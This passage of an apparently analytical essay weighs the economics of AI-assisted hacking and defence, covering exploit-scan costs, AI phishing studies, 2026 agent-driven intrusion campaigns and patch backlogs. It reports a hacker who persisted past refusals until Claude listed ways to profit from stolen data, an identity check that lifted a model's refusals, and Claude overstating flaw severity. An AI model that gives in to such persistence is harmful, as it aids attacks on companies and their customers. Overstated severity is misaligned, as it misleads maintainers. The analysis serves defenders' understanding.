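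Choosing targets better would help attackers, but it is hard. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to pay off when only one target in 10,000 is profitable. The attacker needs a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. By comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If the cost of attacking a target falls tenfold, one success in 200 is enough, and the sign needs to be only 50 times as common. After another tenfold fall, 5 times is enough. This requires the total cost per target to fall, not just the cost of AI tokens.

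Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, goes further, concluding from tests by Irregular and the security company Wiz that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully if an agent can probe a system for a few dollars. Whether that is true depends on how rare profitable targets are. If one target in 50 is profitable, a criminal who attacks at random, at $5 per target, spends an average of $250 to reach a profitable one. If only one in 10,000 is profitable, the average rises to $50,000, and choosing targets carefully still matters.

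### Scanning 2,849 smart contracts

Smart contracts are a good test of the break-even condition because a successful exploit steals cryptocurrency directly. Their code is often public, and researchers can simulate a theft on a copy of the blockchain without anyone losing money.

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues searched blockchain contracts for new flaws in a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes. From 9.4 million contracts that developers had put on one blockchain over six months, they kept the 2,849 that issued a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. The team knew of no flaws in any of them. An agent running on GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract and found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The last column shows what the same scan would cost if the AI model's tokens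 were ten times cheaper.

| | Measured | Tokens ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole scan | $3,476 | $348 |
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 | $174 |
| Average takings per vulnerable contract | $1,847 | $1,847 |
| Profit per vulnerable contract | $109 | $1,673 |
| Total profit | $218 | $3,346 |

The profit rises 15-fold because computing used up 94% of the revenue at the original price. Cheaper tokens would also make contracts with less money worth scanning. The researchers left out about 20,650 contracts that passed every other test but had less than $1,000 available for trading. If flaws are equally common among these contracts, scanning them at $1.22 each would lose money, because a flaw would cost $1,738 to find and yield less than $1,000. At 12 cents each, scanning would be profitable if the average flaw yielded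 more than $174.

The $109 figure is uncertain because it rests on only two finds. A scan that finds two flaws is compatible with a true average of about 0.24 to 7.2 flaws per scan, which would put the cost of each flaw between $480 and $14,400. The original scan may therefore have been lucky to make a profit. If the price fell tenfold, the range would be $48 to $1,440, entirely below the average takings.

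How much an attacker can steal is also uncertain. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. Xiao and colleagues also tested agents on contracts that thieves had already stolen from. Of the 19 recent flaws that the agents exploited, two accounted for 92% of the money. An attacker who scans every new contract might earn little for months and then make a large sum from one.

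Other people were looking for the same flaws. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000. Someone else emptied the first contract and returned the money to its owners. As more people run such scans, each will find fewer flaws that others haven't already found.

The figures also leave out the researchers' own time. At $125 an hour, the $218 profit would pay for less than two hours of work, while $3,346 would pay for almost 27. On the other hand, the agent made only one attempt per contract, and the number of tokens that Anthropic's models needed for a successful exploit fell by 66% to 70% in less than six months as newer models improved. Better models can also get more money out of the same flaw. On one contract in the set of past thefts, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked everything else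 that the flaw affected.

### Targeted phishing

Personal details make phishing messages more convincing, but until recently someone had to research each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that an attacker who does this has to find victims worth much more than average. In one of his examples, a mass mailer reaches 10,000 times as many people as the targeted attacker. To earn more than the mass mailer, the targeted attacker could take 1,000 times as much from each victim and succeed more than ten times as often.

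Language models can now do the research and the writing for personalized phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, tested how much the personal details help. It showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers don't show how many people would click in real life.

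Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured real clicks on emails they sent to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Their system searched the web for each address and wrote the emails with open-weight models on their own machines. They give the cost as about $0.03 per email, though their total of $150 for 3,310 people works out to $0.045. The table assumes that a human takes ten minutes per email at $11 an hour, the average pay at Conti. The last column shows the cost of each click gained over the method in the row above.

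| Emails to 1,000 people | Clicks | Cost of writing | Cost per extra click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | Almost nothing | |
| Personalised by AI | 100 | $30 to $45 | $0.49 to $0.74 |
| Personalised by a human | 242 | About $1,830 | About $13 |

AI personalisation pays if a click is worth more than about 75 cents to the attacker, while human personalisation pays only above about $13. AI has therefore made targeted phishing worthwhile against many people whom a human would not have bothered to research. Further price cuts would make little difference, since even free tokens would save less than 75 cents per extra click. A better model could make more difference by performing closer to human writers. Czybik and colleagues did not try to optimise their system, so AI may already be closer to human performance than their results suggest.

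An earlier experiment found no gap. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and reported click rates of 54% for AI-written emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. But the experiment had only 101 participants, split into four groups. They had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they were probably less wary than people who receive a phishing email without warning. The university results are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

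Heiding and colleagues also estimated that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study, puts the tool's development time at about 260 hours and finds that AI phishing becomes more profitable than human experts' work at around 5,000 targets, or about three minutes of development per target. Coding agents have probably reduced the development time since then, which would make smaller campaigns worthwhile.

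None of these experiments measured how much money an attacker would make. Someone who clicks may not enter a password, the password may not work without a second login check, and the bank may stop the transfer.

### When computing is a small part of the cost

Suppose that tokens make up $50 of an operation that costs $1,000. If their price falls tenfold, the attacker saves $45, or 4.5%. Even free tokens would save only 5%. In general, an r-fold price fall lowers the break-even value by

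s × (1 − 1/r)

where s is the share of the cost that goes on computing. In the smart-contract scan, s was close to 100% because the calculation left out everything else. For most real intrusions it is probably much lower, so this is a serious objection to the idea that cheap tokens will cause a wave of attacks.

But the objection assumes that the attacker saves the $45. An attacker who still spends $50 gets ten times as many tokens. If the chance of success was 20% and rises by 18 points, as in AISI's illustration, the cost per success falls 47%, from $5,000 to about $2,600. The gain is this large because the other costs are also spread over more successes. The gain disappears if the extra tokens don't help, or if the other costs arise only after a success.

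Agents can also do some of the work that the other $950 pays for. The split below is invented, but it shows how much this could matter.

| Cost | Now | Tokens ten times cheaper | Agents also take over work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $50 | $5 | $15 |
| Money laundering | $300 | $300 | $270 |
| Negotiation | $250 | $250 | $50 |
| Servers and stolen passwords | $200 | $200 | $160 |
| Risk of arrest | $200 | $200 | $200 |
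| Total | $1,000 | $955 | $695 |

Money laundering is probably the hardest of these costs to reduce with AI. Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that the supply of money mules limits online bank fraud more than the supply of stolen passwords does. A mule is a person, often unaware of the crime, who receives money from a victim's account and sends it on in a form that banks can't reverse. In their example, a mule receives $100, keeps $10 and forwards $90. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes back the $100, and the mule has lost $90, so each mule is useful only briefly. A criminal who has 1,000 passwords but only enough mules to empty 20 accounts gains nothing from another 1,000 passwords, however cheaply an AI agent steals them.

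This evidence comes from the United States and dates from around 2010, before most criminals used cryptocurrency. Carlini and colleagues cite Bitcoin as a technology that changed the economics of malicious software by making illegal payments easier. Bitcoin didn't make the break-in any cheaper. Agents can write job adverts for money mules and answer their questions, but they can't supply bank accounts in real people's names. Artex users tried to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with faked video, and every recorded attempt failed.

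**Negotiation** is mostly reading and writing, so AI should make it much cheaper. Herley notes that the "Nigerian prince" scam starts with cheap mass emails but then needs a person to manipulate each victim who replies. A language model can carry on such conversations in many languages at once. An exchange of 200 messages of 300 words each would cost about $17 with Claude Opus 5.5, even if the model reread the whole conversation without caching before each reply. But a victim with good backups still won't need the stolen files, so the number of people who pay may rise much less than the number of conversations.

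**Servers and stolen passwords** fall in between. An agent can save labour by setting up servers, replacing those that defenders block and sorting through passwords. But the servers' rent stays the same, and attacking more firms takes more servers and more passwords. Herley also doubts that a script which finds dozens of victims one day will keep finding them at the same rate. When it stops working, someone has to pay for a new method, though agents can probably make that cheaper.

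**The risk of arrest** is harder to price. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley treat it as negligible for internet attackers, but other researchers they cite consider it the main deterrent. If each attack carries a one-in-5,000 chance of arrest and the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid prison, the risk costs $200 per attack, as in the table. Agents lower this risk by replacing accomplices, who might talk to the police. But every attack leaves traces, and so does using a commercial model. An attacker who uses cheap tokens to carry out ten times as many attacks gives the police roughly ten times as many chances to find them.

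## What attackers have done with AI agents

Laboratory tests can measure what a break-in costs, but not whether criminals will pay for it. In October 2026, a security researcher watched one hacker's AI agents get into more than 100 company websites at an estimated cost of $50 per site. Other attackers who used agents in 2026 include a novice, an experienced hacker and an espionage group linked to China. The attackers differed widely in how much of the work they did themselves and in what their agents achieved.

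### The Cairn campaign

Cairn is a free program that coordinates AI agents working towards a goal. The agents post their findings on a shared board and use them to decide what to try next. A person can add hints. Cairn's author denies designing it for hacking.

Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for Cairn control panels that anyone could open and found more than 20 that were probably malicious (*Inside Cairn*, 2026). All their operators seemed to be after money. Fourteen of the panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects between them, appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation.

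Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article, follows one hacker's operation from 25 September. The hacker used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents seemed to run on both DeepSeek and Claude Code. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

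Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $4 per site and $50 per break-in, but he couldn't see how many tokens the agents actually used. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge's estimate combines an average of $5 per project, failures included, with a success rate of about 10%. If the true average was $15 per project, a break-in cost $150 at the same success rate. Different groups also counted different things as a success.

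One person could afford either amount. Even the $1,000 budget of a novice on RAND's scale would have paid for about 20 break-ins at $50 each. The agents probably saved more in labour. At 23 hours each, 100 successful break-ins add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of 40-hour weeks for a human working at the same speed. That total excludes the time the agents spent on some 1,100 sites where they failed.

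Some of the attacks took ingenuity. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for its other systems and came across a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost thirty years, considered this well above amateur level.

The hacker's skill is unknown. Writing the short instructions took little skill, but the hacker also seems to have had an automated system for supplying targets. One task included a list of shops with substantial traffic and a note that a program had checked that each one accepted orders. Ordinary software therefore chose the targets, which saved the cost of having the agents do it. On the other hand, leaving 14 control panels open to the public was careless. The number of people involved is also uncertain,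 since Reuters describes one hacker and Fagerland describes a group.

Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took, and there is no public figure for what the hacker earned from the break-ins. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it. Breaking into a website like these achieves much less than taking over a company's internal network. Fagerland thinks the hacker aimed to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

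A hacker would not have to make much from the average site to cover the $50 spent on tokens. In another campaign driven by AI agents, which the Israeli company Gambit Security documented in September, attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of 24,000 per company. If a tenth of the Cairn break-ins each produced 24,000 records, the hacker would cover the cost of the tokens by making about 2 cents per record. The hacker would still have to find buyers or get money out of the cards.

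### Five operations compared

The table sets the Cairn campaign beside four other operations from 2026. Only the Cairn campaign has a published cost estimate.

| Operation | Operator's skill | AI used | Computing cost | Confirmed result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn campaign, September to October | Unknown | DeepSeek, Claude Code | About $5,000 | More than 100 of over 1,200 sites | Gave short instructions, set up the supply of targets |
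| Lone hacker, reported in June | Low | Mostly Claude, some Codex | Unknown, probably paid by others | At least 14 companies | Gave vague instructions, persisted after refusals |
| Security researcher in China, May | High | DeepSeek | Unknown | None by the agent; 3 organisations and 11 servers by hand | Set the agent's task, carried out every successful attack |
| Attacks on governments and companies, June | Intermediate to advanced | DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Code | Unknown | At least 4 organisations | Worked inside at least one system by hand |
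| Vapor Panda, October | Established espionage group | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Unknown | Activity inside 9 of over 200 organisations | Directed the agents |

### A novice with stolen agents

The lone hacker had broken into a server and was using it to launch further attacks. The server's owner copied the hacker's working folder before removing him and gave it to security researchers, who analyzed it in OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the folder held more than 1,000 agent sessions. The hacker mostly used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, and sometimes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The folder also held other stolen copies of Claude, so he probably paid little or nothing for tokens.

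The hacker's instructions were often only a few words long. Claude looked for exposed services and possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they had worked and collected the data. An earlier RAND study found no statistically significant benefit from giving people AI models to help with hacking tasks, and the participants almost never solved the harder ones. The hacker had newer models than the study's participants did, and he left most of the work to the agent instead of asking it for advice.

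The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. After each break-in, Claude wrote a report that included an estimate of the stolen data's value. Across all the sessions, the two agents blocked only ten requests, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, including extortion and selling access to other criminals, but acting on them takes contacts and experience he may not have had. He also asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it and later revealed his home internet address. For a novice this careless, the risk of arrest could be the largest part of F, the costs other than computing.

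Other evidence suggests that skilled attackers gain more from AI. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, describes prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The hackers ranged from beginners to experts and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos concludes that the less skilled hackers ended up with tools that did little and that they couldn't improve, while the sophisticated ones built effective attack platforms or found a steady supply of zero-days to sell or disclose.

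This difference concerns the tools that hackers build, and a novice whose agent attacks directly may not need any. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the security company CrowdStrike's comparison of four groups active between May and August. Two had sophisticated software around their models, and one of them compromised at least 15 organisations while attacking Argentine health care. The other two showed less technical skill but still got into several targets. Skill may matter most in how deep attackers get and what they take, which counts like these don't measure.

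### An expert whose agent failed

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, investigated an operator in China who describes himself as a security researcher. He ran an agent on DeepSeek and sent it commands through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May, the agent chose its own targets, starting with a program that had only 84 installations on the internet. It found one machine running a vulnerable version, but that machine's settings prevented the attack, and the agent judged the rest not worth the effort.

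The agent then compared ten product families and picked a popular one for which someone had already published exploit code. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China and found three with a vulnerable version. All three attempts to exploit them failed, and a scan of more than 50 other machines found none with the settings that the exploit required. Meanwhile, the operator exploited other known flaws by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers.

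Unit 42 thinks the agent sampled so few machines to save computing. If so, cheaper tokens would have let it check more of them. Fifty failures are compatible with up to 6% of machines having the settings the attack needed, so a search of all 25,209 could have found some victims. The recovered records cover only one session. The agent also moved on from each target quickly, whereas successful Cairn projects ran for almost a day. Unit 42 describes the margin of failure as narrow, but some of these attempts failed because the targets required a login, which is a basic precaution rather than luck.

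Checking thousands of machines for one known flaw doesn't require an agent. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) reports on the Bissa scanner, an ordinary attack program that successfully exploited a single known flaw more than 900 times. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the program, which then did the scanning and attacking itself. AI lowered this attacker's development costs, which are part of F in the profit equation, while each additional target used almost no tokens. A further fall in token prices would therefore hardly affect this kind of operation, even though the scanner compromised more targets than any of the agents in the table.

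### Artex and espionage

Artex, the free hacking program that attackers used to steal model credentials from Amazon's decoy servers, has also been used against real organisations. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links an unidentified attacker to data thefts from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says the thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also describes an attack on customers of an online backup service that gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. Attacking a shared supplier takes less work per victim than breaking into each one separately.

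Some Artex intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that it is especially good at getting in through neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Its activity is easy to notice and may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to react. In at least one case, security software on the victim's machines blocked its attempts to spread to the servers that control the network.

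The best-documented Artex user is an experienced group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes it as China-linked and active since 2021, and reports that it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. When the findings came out, no government or victim had publicly confirmed them.

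*ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity following break-ins at nine organisations, less than 5% of those targeted, though the true number may be higher. At a dozen or more others, the agents tried common passwords or searched for exposed ones. The group probably used Artex to gain more footholds in less time, and its mission stayed the same. At 18 targets a day, it could also include low-priority ones.

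A human operator directed the agents, which shared what they learned, changed course when something blocked them and avoided machines with security software. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) notes that planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices, those tokens would cost about $31 if all were cached and processed off-peak, and about $1,850 if none were cached and all were processed at peak times. Either sum is far above the $5 that NorForge estimated for a Cairn project, but trivial for an espionage group targeting a foreign ministry.

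An operation in June had similar aims but relied more on manual work. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes scans of more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning, and Claude Code ran the commands and built fake login pages. The confirmed victims include a government system in Thailand, another in Afghanistan and two companies in Taiwan. The attackers created test entries by hand in the Thai system. Scanning thousands of machines is cheap with or without AI, so the number scanned is weak evidence of how much the agents contributed.

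### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the total also includes attacks without it, and publicity may have led more companies to look for intruders.

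The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes attack campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The FBI had already started a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against fast, AI-driven intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). According to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026), officials think hackers affiliated with China, using AI, were most likely behind recent break-ins at the CIA and the FBI.

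People can also blame AI for too much. In mid-November, a series of failures hit Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several large banks, just as the FBI published its first warning about Artex. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the failures to Artex.

Falling prices probably explain only part of the autumn rise. If the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, a break-in that cost $50 in October would have cost about $180 in April. That difference could decide whether a small online shop is worth attacking, but it would hardly have deterred an espionage group. Easier tools may also have contributed. Artex, which needs much less setup than a home-made agent, came out in July, and between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had marked it as a favourite within ten weeks. Cheap models also improved over the same months. The available data aren't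 enough to separate these causes.

Anthropic studied people who had used its models for cyber operations and gave each a risk score. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Most of the increase came from harmful activities inside a victim's systems, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. But Anthropic can count only the attackers it detects, so the share could also have risen because the company got better at spotting serious ones or because minor offenders switched to other models.

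### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics point out that the attacks contain little that is new. The NCSC found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not novel, and it thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The FBI likewise describes agents that quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain control of a system. The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also used familiar open-source tools and put their effort into connecting them to Claude, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*.

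This objection counts against predictions of unstoppable attacks, but not against the argument about cost, which also applies to familiar methods. Good security practice helps only where people follow it, and many don't. A fix for the flaw that the Bissa scanner exploited had been available since December 2025, but the operator was still collecting stolen files in April.

Some researchers also doubted the 2025 case itself. Check Point Research explains that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to recognise the attack. That criticism applies less to the 2026 cases, because several security companies have recovered attackers' logs and files from exposed servers.

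The known cases also overrepresent careless attackers, because researchers got those records through the attackers' security mistakes. The Cairn operator left control panels open, the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied published its owner's files by mistake, and Vapor Panda's server was sometimes open to outsiders. All four groups in CrowdStrike's comparison had left their systems accessible too. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the Cairn panels but assumes that state hackers know how to secure theirs. More careful attackers may achieve more per dollar. The known cases are also biased in the other direction, towards agents that succeed, because security companies sell protection against those and have little reason to publicise the ones that fail.

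Criminal forums provide evidence about attackers who haven't exposed a server. Check Point Research found users advising others to run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid monitoring, and comparing AI services with fewer restrictions. These posts show interest in AI and concern about providers' controls, but not how many of the users went on to attack anyone or made money doing so.

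## What the same price falls do for defenders

Defenders buy tokens at the same falling prices as attackers. The benefits to each side might cancel out if an extra dollar of computing always bought as much defence as attack. But much defensive work also takes people's time, and some defenders have far more of that than others.

### Attack and defence on equal budgets

In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer compared attack and defence work in *Beyond Success Rate*. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking tasks. The defence test was a 2017 competition from Splunk, whose software searches computer logs. Agents had to answer 31 questions about how intruders had defaced a fictional company's website and infected its computers with ransomware. Each model tried every task and question three times, usually with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt.

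The researchers measured the effect of spending by rescoring the finished attempts, counting only successes that had cost $0.80 or less. The table compares those scores with the full results.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit | Attack, $2.10 limit | Defence, $0.80 limit | Defence, $2.10 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
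| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10 points on attack but showed no clear gain on defence. It scored 73.9% in a separate defence run with the spending limit doubled to $4.20, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.9 to +6.9 points. However, the agent hardly used the extra money. The second run cost $39 in total and the first $44, which is less than 50 cents per attempt in both. The comparison therefore shows that this agent rarely reached its spending limit, but it can't show what twice the spending would achieve.

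The other models don't all follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence. The researchers' explanation is that an attacking agent uses extra money to explore further and recover from false starts, while an investigating agent often spends it on more searches after missing the important log entry. Opus 4.8 got the best defence score with 603 tool calls, compared with 4,450 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For this kind of work, lower prices may help defenders mainly by making better models affordable.

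Some models refused attack tasks far more often than defence tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts, but refusals occurred in only 5 of its 93 defence attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attack attempts and no defence attempts. After the researchers' account passed an identity check at OpenAI, Sol's attack score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, though other conditions may also have changed between the runs. Refusals and identity checks favour defenders, but attackers could still use DeepSeek V4 Flash, a capable model that refused nothing.

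Both tests are small and public, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. With no tools and no logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the defence points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Remembered answers may be another reason why extra spending helped so little on defence, because a model can recall them without a larger budget.

### Is security a contest of token spending?

Breunig argues that a defender can now secure a system only by spending more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. He compares this to "proof of work" in cryptocurrencies, where computers compete to guess a number and the one that makes the most guesses usually wins. If he is right, the amount a defender has to spend depends on how much an exploit is worth to an attacker, and a fall in token prices doesn't reduce it, because attackers can buy more tokens too.

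The programmer antirez rejects the comparison with proof of work, where enough computing always finds an answer. He argues that a model searching for flaws eventually repeats its ideas, so more computing stops turning up new flaws, and the ones it can't understand stay hidden. He expects the side with better models, and earlier access to them, to win.

Some evidence suggests that searches overlap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its published totals in November because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic told them.

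It also matters who searches first. Suppose that a model finds a certain flaw with probability p in each run. The software's owner makes k runs and fixes the flaw if any of them finds it. An attacker then makes k runs with the same model. The attacker gets the flaw only if the owner missed it, so the chance is

(1 − p)^k × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

| Chance of finding the flaw per run | 35 runs each | 350 runs each |
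|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.08% |
| 0.02% | 0.7% | 6.3% |

If prices fall tenfold and both sides spend as much as before, the easy flaw becomes almost harmless and the hard one becomes nine times as dangerous. After a second tenfold fall, the hard flaw's danger rises to 25%, and a third fall nearly removes it. Equal price falls therefore eventually help an owner who searches first, but until then attackers benefit from the flaws that are still hard to find.

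An owner's search also protects every user of the software, while each attacker has to pay for a separate search. Companies that use the same open-source library can share the cost, as Breunig points out, though a popular library is also worth more to attackers. But Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that attackers can concentrate on the weakest place, while defenders have to protect everything. If a product had 1,000 flaws of the easy kind, the attacker would still have a better-than-even chance of getting at least one after each side had made 350 runs.

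Defenders can afford to search their own code for weaknesses before attackers do. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in which nine government organisations spent £13,000 on tokens to search their own public code. They identified 407 weaknesses, some of which they already knew about, at £32 each in tokens. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. A British security tester might charge $125 an hour, so half an hour spent checking a finding would cost more than the tokens that produced it.

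### From a finding to a fix

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* uses the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. It adds up the cost of a defensive search in five parts:

total cost = finding candidates + checking them + proving their impact + preparing fixes + reviewing and releasing the fixes

Most of the cost of finding vulnerabilities is the price of tokens. People still do much of the work that follows, though AI can reduce the time they need. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, so its staff had to read about five reports for each vulnerability.

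Neither company published the cost, but the paper gives a rough range. If each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000. The search itself might have cost $5,000 to $20,000. If the search cost $10,000 and the checks cost $20,000, a tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total by 30%, from $30,000 to $21,000.

Anthropic's much larger search of open-source software shows where the work piles up. The table uses figures that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

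| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings. It calls human review the slowest step. Between late August and early November, the models found about 11,800 more possible flaws and maintainers fixed about 210, a ratio of more than 50 to one, though some recent reports will lead to fixes later.

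The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the published findings graded by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its detailed ledger listed 202, so the number of fixes is uncertain.

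Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. If each report takes two to eight hours, as he suggests it might, 100 of them would occupy one person full-time for 5 to 20 weeks.

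More accurate reports don't solve this problem, because someone still has to fix each real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, describes a flood of good reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly, and a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average.

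AI can also help write fixes, and companies have used it to repair their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers not having to go through volunteer maintainers.

The bugonomics paper suggests that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for checking reports and write the fixes themselves before contacting a maintainer. It proposes judging this work by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. By that standard, cheaper tokens can make matters worse if they only lead to more unchecked reports.

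### Fixes that users haven't installed

A published fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. The number of published flaws that an organisation still has open is, on average,

open flaws = fixes per year × days to install each / 365

Anthropic mentions that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Suppose that a firm's software used to receive 40 security fixes a year and now receives 200. If the firm takes 30 days to install each fix, the average number of flaws it has left unpatched rises from 3 to 16. If it installs them within two days, the average is about 1, which is lower than before the increase. Exploits for many published flaws now cost only a few dollars, so slow installation has become more dangerous.

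Attackers exploit some flaws before defenders have any time to update. The bugonomics paper cites data on 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them by the day each flaw was published. For the other 71%, a faster update could have prevented at least some attacks.

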